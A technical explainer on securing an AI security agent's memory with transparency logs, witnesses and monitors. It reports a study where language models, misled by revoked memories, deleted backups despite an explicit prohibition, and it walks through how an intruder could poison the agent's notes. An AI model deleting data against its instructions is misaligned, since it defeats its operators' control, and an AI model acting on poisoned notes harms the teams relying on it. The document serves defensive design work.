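Crosby and Wallach also described a way to prove that a search had left nothing out. Each node in the tree summarized the entries below it, such as which servers they came from. When answering a query, the operator could skip a branch only if its summary showed no matching entries, and the auditor could verify this. With such a tree, a team could request every note about 10.2.0.41 and know that the answer was complete, provided auditors had checked the summaries.

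The same summaries allowed the operator to delete old entries and prove that it had kept the ones it was supposed to keep. In one test, the program kept only the events from a single server, which made up 1.92% of all events, and the tree shrank to 2.29% of its original size. After deleting a branch, the operator can no longer produce proofs for checkpoints from that part of the log, so auditors have to check those beforehand. Certificate Transparency's tree does not contain such summaries, which makes it simpler, but checking completeness then requires reading the whole log.

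### Logs published as static files

Certificate Transparency logs originally ran servers that built a proof for each request. Newer logs publish the tree as ordinary files called tiles, and the reader's software builds the proof from them. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (Cox, 2019) compares the tiles to the squares into which Google Maps divides the globe.

A tile eight levels high contains 256 hashes and takes up 8 KB. Once a branch of the tree is full, its hash never changes, so a full tile never changes and any web cache can store it indefinitely. A proof in a log of 100 million records requires three full tiles and a small partial one, or about 24 KB. That is far more data than the 27 hashes in the proof, but proofs for neighbouring records use many of the same tiles, and the operator needs only a file server to deliver them. The reader's software checks the tiles against the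 signed root, so it will reject a false proof even if someone tampers with the cache, though tampering can make a valid proof fail.

A knowledge store is small enough that the agent's machine could simply keep a copy of the whole tree. With 5,000 notes, the tree would fill 19 full tiles and two partial ones, about 160 KB in all.

Cox also has the reader's software remember the size and root of the latest log it has verified. To read a newer record, the software fetches the latest checkpoint, verifies a consistency proof before accepting it, and then checks the record's inclusion proof. If an operator ever shows such a reader a false history, every later checkpoint it sends that reader must extend the false history, so comparing one with another reader's checkpoint would reveal the deception, even years later.

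Google's *Tessera v1.0 is here* announced the general release of Tessera, a code library for tiled logs that saves teams from writing their own log software. Developers build Tessera directly into their application, whereas Google's earlier software, Trillian, ran as a set of separate services. Google reports more than 10,000 new entries a second with an ordinary file system and 5,000 a second on its own cloud. Both rates are far higher than a security team that changes its notes 20 times a day would need.

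Valsorda added a transparency log to a keyserver, a service that looks up people's public keys, by changing only about 250 lines of code. The Tessera library stores that log as files in a directory. The same library also underlies a Certificate Transparency server, which transparency.dev's *Introducing TesseraCT* presents as a cheaper way to run the large public logs.

Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, has also moved to tiles. Its public log, Rekor, records signatures on software so that developers can look for ones they did not make. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* describes several design choices that would matter in a log of security notes:

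- The log returns an inclusion proof when it accepts an entry, and Sigstore advises users to store the proof next to the software it belongs to. A team could store the scanner note's proof alongside the note in the same way, and check it later without contacting the log.
- Rekor v2 collects new entries into batches, so a response takes a few seconds. An agent that saves memories constantly could continue working in the meantime, but it would have no proof for the newest ones.
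- Sigstore removed the search index, which had only ever been a best-effort service, and plans a separate index that users can verify. Until then, anyone who wants all entries by a particular signer has to read the log or run a monitor.
- The log no longer issues signed timestamps. Sigstore's client software gets them from a separate service.
- Sigstore will replace the log regularly and freeze the old one. The 2025 log accepted entries from 6 October 2025, and Sigstore warns developers against writing its address permanently into their programs.

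Rekor v2 does not store attestations, which are signed statements about how software was built or tested, so users have to keep these themselves. A security team that modelled its log on Rekor could detect that a scanner note had changed but would need another copy to restore the original text.

### Receipts and rules for admission

A note may have to travel between organisations, for instance when a managed security provider maintains it for a customer. The customer's agent then needs a proof in a format it can read. RFC 9942 defines such a format, and RFC 9943 describes the service that issues the proof. Both RFCs date from June 2026.

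*CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) specifies the format. A receipt for the scanner note would contain the log's size (8), the note's position (4), the three hashes of the inclusion proof and the operator's signature on the root. The customer can verify it offline with the operator's public key.

The receipt usually omits the root, so the verifying software has to compute it from the note and the three hashes before checking the signature against it. If the receipt included the root, a careless program might check the signature without checking that the note led to that root. Receipts can also carry consistency proofs, and for these Steele and colleagues recommend that software return a single yes-or-no answer, so that nobody mistakes a valid signature for a valid proof.

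Receipts reveal the size of the log. Steele and colleagues give the example of a log of only breach notices, where each receipt would reveal how many breaches came before it. If a log contained only suppression notes, customers could similarly see how many exemptions the provider had made.

Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, define who may put what into the log. They wrote RFC 9943 for claims about software, such as lists of components or results of malware scans, but much of it would suit security notes too. The process has four steps:

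1. An issuer signs a statement. Its header identifies the issuer and the subject, which in the running example could be the analyst and the host 10.2.0.14.
2. The log service verifies the signature and checks that it trusts the issuer.
3. The service applies its registration policy, which is its own set of rules for what to accept.
4. It adds the statement to the log and returns a receipt.

The registration policy gives a team some control over poisoned entries. For example, a policy might accept suppression notes only from senior analysts and reject those from a web crawler or the agent itself. The service must also record the policy and its list of trusted issuers in the log, and use the most recently recorded version. An administrator who temporarily loosens the rules to let in a false note therefore leaves evidence, and an auditor can rerun the checks that applied at the time.

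The policy would not stop someone who had stolen a senior analyst's signing key. Birkholz and colleagues write that registering a statement proves only that an issuer produced it. Issuers may make false statements, and different issuers may contradict one another. When circumstances change, the issuer should register a new statement about the same subject, and the reader has to decide which statements to rely on.

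If a document is too large or too sensitive to send to the log service, an issuer can sign its hash instead.

### What to put in a leaf

A log entry for a knowledge store should describe a change to a note, because the note's text alone would not show who wrote it or what it replaced. In PunkGo, which offers a partial model, Zhang gives each event an identifier and a sequence number, and records the actor, the type of action, its target, its content, a hash of the content and the time. Actions happen once, but notes change, so a note's log entry also needs a version number and a reference to the previous version.

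For the original scanner note, a leaf might look like this:

| Field | Example | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | scanner-exemption-01 | Connects all versions of the same note |
| Version | 1 | Makes a missing version obvious |
| Operation | Create | Separates new notes from updates, deletions and restores |
| Content hash | SHA-256 of the note | Fixes exactly what the agent should read |
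| Writer | The analyst's account and signature | Shows whose key approved the change |
| Time | 1 March 2026, 09:30 UTC | Helps investigators match the change to other events |
| Predecessor | None | Would contain the leaf hash of the previous version |

If the team moves the scanner to 10.2.0.20 on 20 March, the application adds a second leaf with the same identifier, version 2, the operation "update" and L4 as its predecessor. An auditor finds the current versions by reading the log from the beginning and keeping the latest leaf for each identifier. This takes moments for a few thousand notes, so a small team can do without the verifiable indexes that large public logs need.

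Suppose an intruder with a stolen account adds version 3, which contains 10.2.0.41. The log accepts it, and both proofs succeed. But investigators who trace a wrongly closed alert to that note can find the account and the time in the leaf, then follow the predecessor to version 2, which has the right address. They can also look up every other leaf that the same account wrote. If version 3's predecessor were L4 instead of the leaf for version 2, that would also be worth investigating, because two analysts may have edited the note at once or somebody may have wanted to bypass version 2.

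As in the nr-vault chain, a field outside the hash is unprotected, so the content hash should also cover details such as the note's expiry date. The writer's signature should cover all the other fields in the leaf, so nobody can copy a genuine signature onto a different operation or version.

Each deletion needs its own leaf in the log. An auditor who finds a note in the log but not in the database can then look for the deletion leaf, and can treat its absence as a sign of tampering.

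A leaf's timestamp is only as reliable as the clock or person that supplied it. The leaf's position in the log is better evidence of order, but it shows the order in which the log received notes, not the order in which analysts wrote them. RFC 9943 warns readers not to assume that the two orders match unless the registration policy guarantees it.

A hash cannot restore the text, so the team also has to keep every version of the note, either in the log or in write-once storage. Write-once storage keeps sensitive text out of the log, and the team can check a recovered copy against the content hash, but it then has two systems to protect.

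### Cryptographic assumptions

The proofs work only if nobody can find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. Cox notes that SHA-1 was a reasonable choice in 1995, but that researchers had demonstrated a practical way to break it by 2017. He expects SHA-256 to be broken eventually too.

The consequences of breaking SHA-256 would depend on the kind of attack. The attack on SHA-1 lets someone create two documents with the same hash, but not match the hash of a document somebody else wrote. With a similar attack on SHA-256, an intruder could create a harmless note and a harmful one with the same hash, log the harmless one, and later replace it with the harmful one in the database, and the inclusion check would still pass. Replacing an honest analyst's scanner note would take a stronger attack that finds a second input for a hash already in the log.

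To change hash functions, a team would have to build a new tree from the original entries rather than convert the old one, preferably while SHA-256 was still sound, and record the old log's last root in the new log. It would need the text of the notes as well as the leaves, because the content hashes in the leaves would also need replacing. Other software would have to recognise the new tree too. RFC 9942 requires a separate registration for each hash function and itself registers only the SHA-256 version.

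The security of the signatures is a separate assumption. Many logs sign checkpoints with Ed25519, while the examples in RFC 9942 use ES256. Steele and colleagues recommend a signature scheme that uses the same hash function as the tree, so that the log depends on fewer components. ES256 meets this recommendation for a SHA-256 tree, but Ed25519 does not because it uses SHA-512 internally.

Someone who learned to forge a log's signatures could make a convincing checkpoint for a false history and show it to a new reader. But the forger still couldn't connect that history to the root in a genuine checkpoint that a reader had already saved, because the consistency check relies on hashes.

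A large enough quantum computer could forge both Ed25519 and ES256 signatures but would have much less effect on SHA-256, so preparing for one mostly means changing the signature scheme. ML-DSA, a post-quantum scheme that the US standards agency NIST published in 2024, has signatures of at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519. With ML-DSA, the hashes and signature in a receipt from a million-entry log would take up about 3 KB instead of 0.7 KB. The log would hardly grow, because the operator signs checkpoints rather than individual proofs.

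A single post-quantum signature on the current root would cover the whole history up to that point, because the root depends on every entry in the log. The operator would not have to re-sign old entries one by one. The operator does need to make that signature before anyone can forge the old kind, and auditors need to save it. The analysts' signatures inside the leaves would become forgeable later, but a forger could not insert a forged signature into a leaf that an authenticated root already covers.

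## Who checks the log, and what they are allowed to see

An auditor can use a saved checkpoint to catch an operator who rewrites old entries, but not one who leaves those entries unchanged and keeps two versions of everything after them.

### Two histories with valid proofs

Suppose the team's log has eight entries, and the agent and the auditor have both saved the size-8 checkpoint. An intruder who has taken over the log server and its signing key writes two versions of the ninth entry. The auditor's version is a routine change to the on-call rota, while the agent's version moves the scanner exemption to 10.2.0.41. The intruder signs a size-9 checkpoint for each version.

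In a split view, the agent and the auditor receive different histories of the same log. Both histories begin with the same eight entries, so the consistency check passes for the agent and for the auditor. The agent also gets a valid inclusion proof for the false note, while the auditor reads all nine entries of the other history and finds nothing wrong.

The two size-9 checkpoints have different roots but the same operator's signature, so anyone who sees both has proof of misconduct. Agents and auditors could therefore send each other the checkpoints they receive, which log designers call gossip. Valsorda argues in *Modern Transparency Logs* that gossip does not protect against the compromise of a system. Gossip may come too late for a security agent, which may close an alert minutes after reading the false note, before anyone has compared checkpoints. An intruder inside the network might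 also block the messages.

### How a witness cosigns a checkpoint

A witness is an independent party that countersigns a checkpoint after verifying that the log has only grown. If the agent rejects checkpoints without enough of these cosignatures, the comparison takes place before the agent uses the note. An open specification, *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, sets out the exchange. When the log grows from eight entries to nine, it works like this:

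1. The log sends the witness the old size, a consistency proof from size 8 to size 9, and the new checkpoint.
2. The witness checks the log's signature with a public key it already has.
3. It checks that 8 is the size of the last checkpoint it cosigned for this log. If not, it rejects the request and returns the size it has on record.
4. It verifies the consistency proof. If the log has submitted the same size again, the root must also be the same.
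5. It saves the new checkpoint, then returns a cosignature that includes the time.

If the intruder submits the auditor's history first, the witness saves its root for size 9. The witness will then reject the agent's history, which has a different root for the same size. Adding a tenth entry to the agent's history does not help, because no valid consistency proof connects the longer history to the saved root.

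The witness has to check the old size and save the new checkpoint as one indivisible operation. Otherwise, if two requests overlap, the witness might approve sizes 9 and 12, save 12, and then overwrite it with 9. Its saved checkpoint would no longer cover the last three entries, so it could later cosign different ones in their place.

Witnesses need few resources to run because they keep only the latest checkpoint for each log and never need the entries. According to Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, collecting cosignatures adds less than a second when the log publishes a checkpoint. The documentation for *Witness* (2025), an open-source witness program, shows a checkpoint from the log for Google's Pixel phones. The checkpoint covers 611 entries and has three signatures, one from the log and two from small hardware devices that act as witnesses.

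### How many witnesses are enough

Valsorda's keyserver requires cosignatures from any two of three witnesses. Google's TrustFabric team, the VPN company Mullvad and Geomys run one each. Geomys, Valsorda's organisation, also operates the keyserver. If Geomys became dishonest, it could show one history to TrustFabric and a different one to Mullvad and cosign both itself, so each history would have two valid cosignatures.

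A little arithmetic shows how to prevent this. Suppose there are n witnesses, the agent requires a cosignatures, and the auditor requires b. The two groups of cosigners have at least a + b − n members in common. An honest witness cosigns only one of the two histories, so a split view is impossible if

a + b − n > the number of dishonest witnesses

If both sides require two of the three witnesses, they may have only one witness in common, and one dishonest witness can defeat the scheme. If the auditor requires all three, the overlap is two, and the scheme can tolerate one dishonest witness, but the auditor has to wait whenever any witness is offline. In a larger example from Valsorda, clients accept any three of ten witness operators, so whoever monitors the log needs cosignatures from at least eight.

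*The Agent Record* (1F916 Protocol Project, 2026), a draft specification for witnessed logs of AI agents' histories and memories, notes that if a witness has no earlier checkpoint to compare, its cosignature shows only that the operator signed the current one. An intruder could create this situation by renaming the log or deleting the witness's saved state. The draft therefore forbids verifiers from reporting a record as witnessed based only on a witness's first observation.

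The software that checks the proofs also needs checking. The project found that its own verifier would accept forged inclusion and consistency proofs for logs with more than 2<sup>32</sup> (about four billion) entries, because of the way the code halved large numbers. No security team will write that many notes, but a dishonest operator could claim to have them, because the operator states the log's size.

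### Genuine checkpoints that are out of date

An operator can also hide an entry without creating a second history. Suppose the false note about 10.2.0.41 is in the only version of the log, and the witnesses have cosigned size 9. Whenever the auditor asks for the latest checkpoint, the operator sends the one for size 8. Its signatures are all valid, but the auditor does not learn that a ninth entry exists.

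Design notes from Sigsum (2021), a project that builds transparency logs for signatures, call this a slow-down attack and note that it leaves no misbehaviour to prove afterwards, since neither the log nor the witnesses signed anything false. One contributor wanted witnesses to vouch for the time of each checkpoint. Another thought that the people checking the log should instead collect checkpoints from several places, because the attack works only if the operator is their sole source. The first contributor replied that this was a heavy burden and easy to misconfigure.

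*Transparency Log Cosignatures*, the current specification, defines a timestamped cosignature as a statement that a checkpoint was the largest consistent version of the log the witness had seen at that time. An auditor can therefore reject a checkpoint whose cosignatures are too old. The agent should do the same, or an operator could show it an old checkpoint to hide that an analyst had withdrawn a note.

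A log must obtain fresh cosignatures even when it has no new entries, or readers will mistake inactivity for an attack. Valsorda's keyserver publishes a checkpoint at least every 24 hours, so its readers could reject any checkpoint much more than a day old. The original code did not verify the checkpoint's age when someone read through the log, but Valsorda later added that check in about 15 lines.

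A witness's timestamp covers only what that witness has seen. An operator could stop sending new checkpoints to one witness and have it cosign size 8 again every day. The auditor would notice only if they also required a cosignature from a witness that had already cosigned size 9. That witness would not cosign size 8 again, so its last timestamp on the old checkpoint would eventually expire. The witness protocol states that auditors may need more cosignatures than ordinary readers, but does not specify how they should get them.

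Nobody can prove later that a witness's clock was right. Sigsum compares this to someone forgetting to sign a dated document and then signing it two weeks later under the old date. Readers have to trust that enough of the witnesses don't backdate their signatures.

### Monitors and the certificates for 1.1.1.1

Witnesses would cosign a log that contained the false scanner note, because they check how the log has grown, not what its entries contain. A monitor reads the entries and looks for ones that should not be there, such as this note. Unauthorised certificates disclosed in September 2025 show what can happen when nobody monitors a log properly.

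The address 1.1.1.1 belongs to Cloudflare's public DNS resolver, a service that looks up the IP addresses of websites. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), a Croatian certificate authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for the address between February 2024 and August 2025 without Cloudflare's permission. Fina revoked five of them within about half an hour. The other seven remained valid for about nine days to more than three months. Fina said an error occurred when entering the IP addresses during a test of its systems. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had used the certificates in an attack.

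The certificates were in public transparency logs, but nobody reported them for more than 18 months. A post about them appeared on Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Cloudflare received two reports through its vulnerability disclosure programme on 2 and 3 September and misjudged both. *Incident Report* (Youfu Zhang, 2025), a message sent to a public mailing list on 3 September, listed three of the certificates and finally got Cloudflare's attention. Cloudflare declared an incident about 70 minutes after its team picked up the message, and Fina had revoked all the certificates by the next morning.

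Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice. It operates transparency logs itself, and runs a monitor that alerts customers to unexpected certificates. It gives three reasons why it missed these:

- Its system did not send alerts about certificates for IP addresses.
- It had not set up enough filtering to pick out the suspicious certificates among the very large number issued for its names.
- Because the alerts were so noisy, it had not turned them on for all its domains.

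Cloudflare also calls the detection lucky. Browsers reject certificates that are not in the logs, but most DNS software does not, so Fina could have kept the certificates out of the logs and DNS clients that trusted Fina would still have accepted them. An agent that accepts notes without proof that they were logged has the same weakness, because an intruder can give it an unlogged note that monitors will not see.

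Once participants in the mailing-list discussion knew where to look, they found more certificates within two days: a suspicious one for 2.2.2.2, an address assigned to Oracle, and Fina certificates for private addresses such as 10.1.134.20.

### Monitoring a security team's notes

A monitor for the scanner notes needs permission to read them but should not be able to write or approve them. The network team would be a good candidate because it knows which machine is the scanner. Internal audit or the customer of a managed security provider would also be good candidates. The triage agent would be a poor choice because it reads the same notes, and a poisoned entry could influence its judgement.

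The monitor can run automatic rules over each new entry. Useful ones would raise an alert when:

- a note exempts an address that the asset inventory does not list as a scanner;
- a note exempts a whole address range, or has no expiry date;
- the writer is a web crawler, the agent itself, or an account that has never written an exemption before;
- one account writes many exemptions in a short time;
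- the monitor cannot obtain the text that belongs to a logged hash.

The inventory rule would catch the note about 10.2.0.41 if the inventory comes from a system the intruder cannot edit. It would miss a false note about the real scanner, such as one that extends the exemption from port scans to password guessing. A rule could also compare the permitted activities, but free text is hard to check with a rule, so somebody has to read it.

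A team that makes 20 changes a day can have a person read every new exemption, which makes its task much easier than Cloudflare's. But the first of Cloudflare's failures could easily recur on a small scale. A rule that matches "10.2.0.41" might miss the same machine when it is identified by its hostname, its IPv6 address or a range that includes it. The team could test for this by occasionally logging a harmless exemption for a machine that does not exist and measuring how long it takes someone to respond.

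### Does a private log add anything?

Someone might object that a transparency log makes little sense inside one company. If the same administrators run the log, the database and the monitor, they can make all three agree. Locked storage is simpler and already keeps the original note from being deleted. Valsorda calls logs without protection against split views "just a complicated signature algorithm", which supports the objection.

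A private log gets its value from witnesses outside the administrators' control. A locked bucket preserves whatever an administrator puts in it, so an administrator could keep two buckets with conflicting histories, and the storage provider would protect both. A witness that had cosigned one history would refuse to cosign the other.

A company can also use an outside witness without showing it any notes. The witness receives only the log's name, its size, the root hash and, if the log has grown since the witness last cosigned a checkpoint, the few hashes in a consistency proof. The witness could be the parent company's audit department, a customer, or another firm that wants the same service in return. Public witnesses also exist, but the network Valsorda used publishes a list of the logs it covers, so outsiders would know the log exists. Any witness can see how fast the log grows, and a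 sudden burst of entries might reveal that the team was handling an incident. Publishing checkpoints at fixed intervals would hide the exact timing of changes but not their number.

The 1F916 draft takes a similar position on agent memory. If all the proofs check out but no witness has cosigned, the verifier must report the record as "consistent-unwitnessed". Under the draft, an operator with full control can still make an agent do anything, and the design is meant only to stop the operator from denying it later. The project runs a registry for more than 600 AI agents, but as of August 2026 nobody outside the project had built a verifier from the draft.

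A small team with a single agent probably needs only locked storage and anchors kept elsewhere. Witnesses are more useful when several parties rely on the same notes, such as a managed provider and its customers, or when the team does not want to trust whoever runs the log.

### Logging notes without revealing them

A monitor usually downloads the whole log, so anyone who monitors it can read everything in the leaves. If the leaves contain security notes, they could give an intruder a list of machines to scan from without raising an alarm.

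Valsorda had a similar problem with the keyserver, where people use email addresses to look up keys for age, a file-encryption tool. In the first version, each log entry contained an email address and a key, so anyone could download every user's email address. Replacing each address with its hash would not have solved this, because an attacker could hash a long list of likely addresses and look for matches.

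Guessing is even easier with the scanner note. About 16.8 million addresses begin with 10, and a laptop can hash them all in seconds. Hashing the full sentence instead of the address helps little if the team writes all its exemptions in the same words, because the address is then the only part an attacker has to guess. The Spanish and EU data protection authorities (AEPD and EDPS) discuss this risk in *Introduction to the hash function as a personal data pseudonymisation technique* (2019). Their example, according to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority and EDPS Release Guidance on Hashing for Data Pseudonymization*, is a set of hashes that an attacker knows were made from the phone numbers of one Spanish operator's customers.

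The usual protection is a salt, a long random value that the application joins to the text before hashing. The application stores the salt with the note, so an authorised reader can recompute the hash but nobody else can test guesses. But a fresh salt for each entry makes searching impossible. Two entries about 10.2.0.14 would have unrelated hashes, so a monitor could not tell that they concerned the same machine.

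Valsorda solved the search problem with a verifiable random function (VRF), which works like a hash with a private key and a public key. Only the holder of the private key can compute the output for a given email address, and the holder can also produce a proof that lets anyone with the public key verify the output. Each address has exactly one valid output, so the server cannot file a false key under a second output and hide it from the owner's search.

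In the finished keyserver, each log entry is 96 bytes long. The first 64 are the VRF output for the email address, and the other 32 are the SHA-256 hash of the public key. It works as follows:

1. When a user sets a key, the server computes the VRF output and proof, saves the key in its database and adds the entry to the log.
2. When somebody looks up the user, the server returns the key, the VRF proof, an inclusion proof and a cosigned checkpoint. The client verifies all of them.
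3. To monitor an address, its owner asks the server for the VRF proof and every key it has ever stored for that address. The owner's software reads through the log for entries with the matching VRF output. If one contains a hash that does not belong to any key on the list, the software reports an error.

The server has to save the key before it logs the hash. If it logged the hash and then lost the key, a monitor could not tell whether the key was lost or the server was hiding a malicious key.

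Attackers can still query the server one address at a time, but the server can limit how fast they do it. Keeping the keys themselves out of the log also stops pranksters from using it to publish offensive messages permanently. An age key is a string of letters and digits, so it can be made to spell out words. Permanent entries are a greater concern in a security log, since analysts' notes may contain stolen passwords or pieces of malware.

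A security team could copy most of the design, using the VRF output for 10.2.0.14 as the identifier that links all notes about that machine. It would also need to salt the hash of the text, because someone could guess what the scanner note says. The keyserver doesn't use a salt because public keys are too random to guess.

The VRF also restricts what a monitor can find. The owner of 10.2.0.14 can look up every note about that machine without reading any others. But a monitor that sees only VRF outputs and hashes would not recognise the exemption for 10.2.0.41 as a problem unless it looked up that address, so at least one monitor needs to read the text of the notes.

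### Erasing personal data

Some notes are about people. An analyst might write that Maria Costa is working from Brazil until June and that sign-ins from there are expected. If she later asks the company to erase the note, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may require the company to comply, but entries cannot be removed from the log.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, finished its *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* in July 2026. The guidelines address a closely related problem, personal data in distributed ledgers, but parts of them exclude ledgers that a single organisation runs for itself. The board says its suggested safeguards could still be useful for those ledgers, so they are a reasonable guide for a private log.

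The EDPB does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the law. It regards a salted or keyed hash of personal data as personal data. Once the organisation has deleted the salt or key, the hash should no longer be linkable to the original, as long as the algorithm remains secure and the secret never leaked. The board generally considers hashes without a salt or key too weak for a public blockchain. Its advice is not entirely consistent. It recommends keyed hashes for data that has to be represented on the chain, but elsewhere advises against recording personal data there even in hashed or encrypted form, because erasure is so difficult.

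The simplest design keeps the text and salt outside the log and deletes both on request. The leaf with its salted hash stays, so every inclusion and consistency proof still works. After that, an auditor can see that an entry existed, when the log accepted it and whose key signed it, but can't read its text. If the agent wrongly closed an alert because of the entry, nobody can check whether the entry was poisoned.

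Deleting the text is harder if the team keeps copies in locked storage, which may block deletion for months. To prepare for this, the team can encrypt each note with its own key before storing it. Destroying the key then makes every copy unreadable, including the locked ones. The EDPB warns that the copies stay unreadable only until somebody breaks the encryption, and that the method fails if the key has already leaked. It would also fail if a backup contained the key. Auditors cannot verify that a key was destroyed. An administrator who claims to have destroyed one may have kept a copy, or may have destroyed it to conceal a false note.

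The keyserver responds to a deletion request by withholding the VRF output for the person's email address. Other people then can't find that user's entries unless they saved the output earlier. But the operator still has the private VRF key, which it needs for other users, so it can recompute the output at any time. By the EDPB's reasoning, the entries would probably still count as personal data for the operator.

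A witness outside the company, by contrast, has only root hashes and log sizes. The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation may help here. Chatzitheodorou explains in *It's all 'relative'* that the draft allows the same data to be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on the means each is likely to use to identify someone.

The analyst who wrote the note also has rights. An account name in the leaf identifies that analyst, and the EDPB points out that a public key can too. The team could instead log a random identifier and keep the list of names elsewhere. If it later deleted a name, investigators could still group that analyst's entries but could not tell who wrote them.

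The EDPB says that a later entry cancelling an inaccurate note can sometimes satisfy a person's right to correction, so the note may not need to be erased. Append-only logs already handle changes this way.

For each erasure, the team should log a tombstone, just as it logs a leaf for each deletion. The tombstone records which leaf lost its text, who approved the erasure and when, without repeating any of the personal data.

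An intruder with a stolen account could try to exploit this procedure by logging the false exemption for 10.2.0.41, scanning the network for a week, and then submitting an erasure request that claims the note contains personal data. The log would show a valid entry followed by a valid tombstone, and the best evidence of the attack would be gone. To make this harder, the team could require a second person to read the note and approve its erasure, and block the erasure until a monitor has checked the text and recorded the result.

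## Checking logged memories when the agent reads them

A transparency log can prove that someone changed the scanner note only if a person or program compares the note with the log. If an attacker changes the address in the database to 10.2.0.41 and the agent reads only the database, the agent will close alerts from the attacker's machine, even though the log still holds a hash of the genuine note.

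Databases with built-in tamper detection can have the same gap. Microsoft's SQL Server and Azure SQL offer ledger tables, which hash every transaction and link the hashes in a chain. Customers can save the latest hash, called a digest, outside the database, but they have to run a separate procedure to compare the tables with it. Vanhove (2026) writes in *Why ledger verification is non-negotiable* that many of Microsoft's customers turn on ledger tables but skip this step.

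The big AI vendors' retrieval services give customers even less to check retrieved text against. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of runtime controls on AI systems, examined four vendors, including AWS, OpenAI and Google, and found that none provides cryptographic provenance for the documents its models search. The services return links to sources, but no hash or signature ties a citation to the text the model received.

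### The read path

A team can close the gap with a small program that stands between the database and the prompt. For the scanner note, it would work like this:

1. Fetch the note, its log leaf and an inclusion proof.
2. Hash the note and compare the result with the content hash in the leaf.
3. Verify the writer's signature on the leaf.
4. Verify the inclusion proof against a recent checkpoint that enough witnesses have cosigned.
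5. If every check passes, put the note in the prompt. Otherwise, leave it out and report the failure.

If an intruder edits only the text, the check fails at step 2. If the intruder also changes the content hash to match, the signature becomes invalid and the check fails at step 3. An intruder with a stolen signing key can pass step 3 but then has to add the false note to the log, where a monitor can see it.

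The public keys and the checkpoint must come from outside the database. *MEMMARK* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for showing who produced a copied or leaked agent memory. It points out that provenance fields inside an untrusted copy are circular evidence, because whoever rewrote the memory could also have rewritten those fields. The system stores an inclusion proof with each record, so a verifier can check a surviving record against a signed root even if the rest of the log is gone.

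The program also has to put the exact bytes it hashed into the prompt. If it checks the note and then fetches it again, an intruder could change the note in between. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) describes a similar problem inside the software that runs the language model. This software keeps intermediate results from earlier prompts for reuse, and those results can be invalid even when every stored record is correct, so checking the database would not reveal the problem.

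Refusing an entry can be unsafe. Without the scanner note, the agent leaves some harmless alerts open, which takes a little of an analyst's time. But if another note records that 10.2.0.41 belongs to a known attacker, refusing it might lead the agent to close an alert that it should have escalated. An intruder who can edit the database could exploit this by changing one character of that note so that the program rejects it. The program should therefore report to the agent that a relevant note failed verification, and the agent should then leave the alert for a person.

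### How long an edit can act

The alternative to checking every read is to audit the whole store periodically. Microsoft's *Database verification* describes a procedure for ledger tables that scans the tables and their history, recomputes the hash of every row and compares the results with the saved digests. This can take a lot of computing power on a large database, so Microsoft recommends running it at quiet times and lets the customer decide how often. It also advises checking where the digests come from, because a privileged user might have redirected them to storage without a lock.

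If the team audits its notes every night at 2:00 and an intruder changes the scanner note at 3:00, the agent could rely on the false address for 23 hours before the next audit. If the edit comes at a random time, the average wait for an audit is 12 hours. At about a minute each, an agent like Google's could investigate more than a thousand alerts in 23 hours.

An intruder might also escape the audit by changing the address directly in storage at 3:00, scanning the network, and restoring the original at 4:00. The note would then match its hash at the next audit. A check at read time would catch the false note the first time the agent retrieved it, before it reached the prompt.

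A check at read time covers only the notes the agent reads. An altered note about a rarely used server could go unnoticed for months, possibly until after the team's clean backups have expired. The check also misses deleted notes, because the agent never reads them. Microsoft gives a similar reason for regular audits, which is to avoid having to restore a database from days or months earlier. A team should both check notes at read time and regularly audit the whole store. With a few thousand notes, it can run the full audit every hour.

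### Authentic notes that are out of date

An inclusion proof stays valid after a newer version replaces the entry. If the database still returns version 1 of the scanner note after version 2 has moved the exemption to 10.2.0.20, every check on the read path passes. The agent will keep ignoring port scans from 10.2.0.14, which may now be assigned to a user's laptop.

This happens in ordinary memory systems without any attacker. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five memory systems for AI agents. They gave each system an old policy and the newer one that replaced it, asked an ordinary question, and passed the results to a language model, which had to choose between a safe and an unsafe action. The test covered nine scenarios and nine models, with ten trials of each combination.

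Two of the systems, Graphiti and mem0, returned the old policy in every scenario and ranked it above the new one, though Shen and colleagues had switched off a mem0 filter that normally hides expired memories. The models then chose the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%). When the researchers left out memories marked as revoked, no model chose the unsafe action. Telling the model to ignore superseded facts lowered the rate only to 37.2%, because the prompt didn't show which policy was the old one.

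In an incident response scenario, the revoked policy required the agent to delete all backups if it suspected a breach, but the prompt forbade this without written approval from the chief information security officer. The models still chose to delete the backups in 46.1% of trials. They chose the unsafe action much less often when it was more obviously wrong, and never chose to delete audit logs.

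The filter works only if the system has recorded that the old policy is revoked. Shen and colleagues also gave each system the policies as plain text that said one replaced the other, and left it to work out the change. Graphiti recorded the change in four of the nine scenarios, Zep in six, and three other systems in none. Zep did not show the revoked status to applications, so they could not filter on it.

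Shen and colleagues then wrote a guard that looks for contradictory memories and withholds the older one. An early version used the order of the search results to infer which memory was older. On a system that supplied no dates, it withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%. A transparency log would have supplied a reliable order for the memories.

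Provenance checks cannot help here because the old policy did come from the organisation. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), a study of memories that agents inherit from earlier work, similarly points out that the link from a memory to its source stays correct even after a newer record has replaced that source. Ding and colleagues found that only 87 of the works they surveyed dealt with validating a memory before use, most of them indirectly, and that almost no system enforces this validation.

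### Predecessor links without forks

The log leaves described earlier contain a version number and the hash of the previous version's leaf. If the log also rejects a second successor to any version, each note's history has no branches, and the last version in it is the current one.

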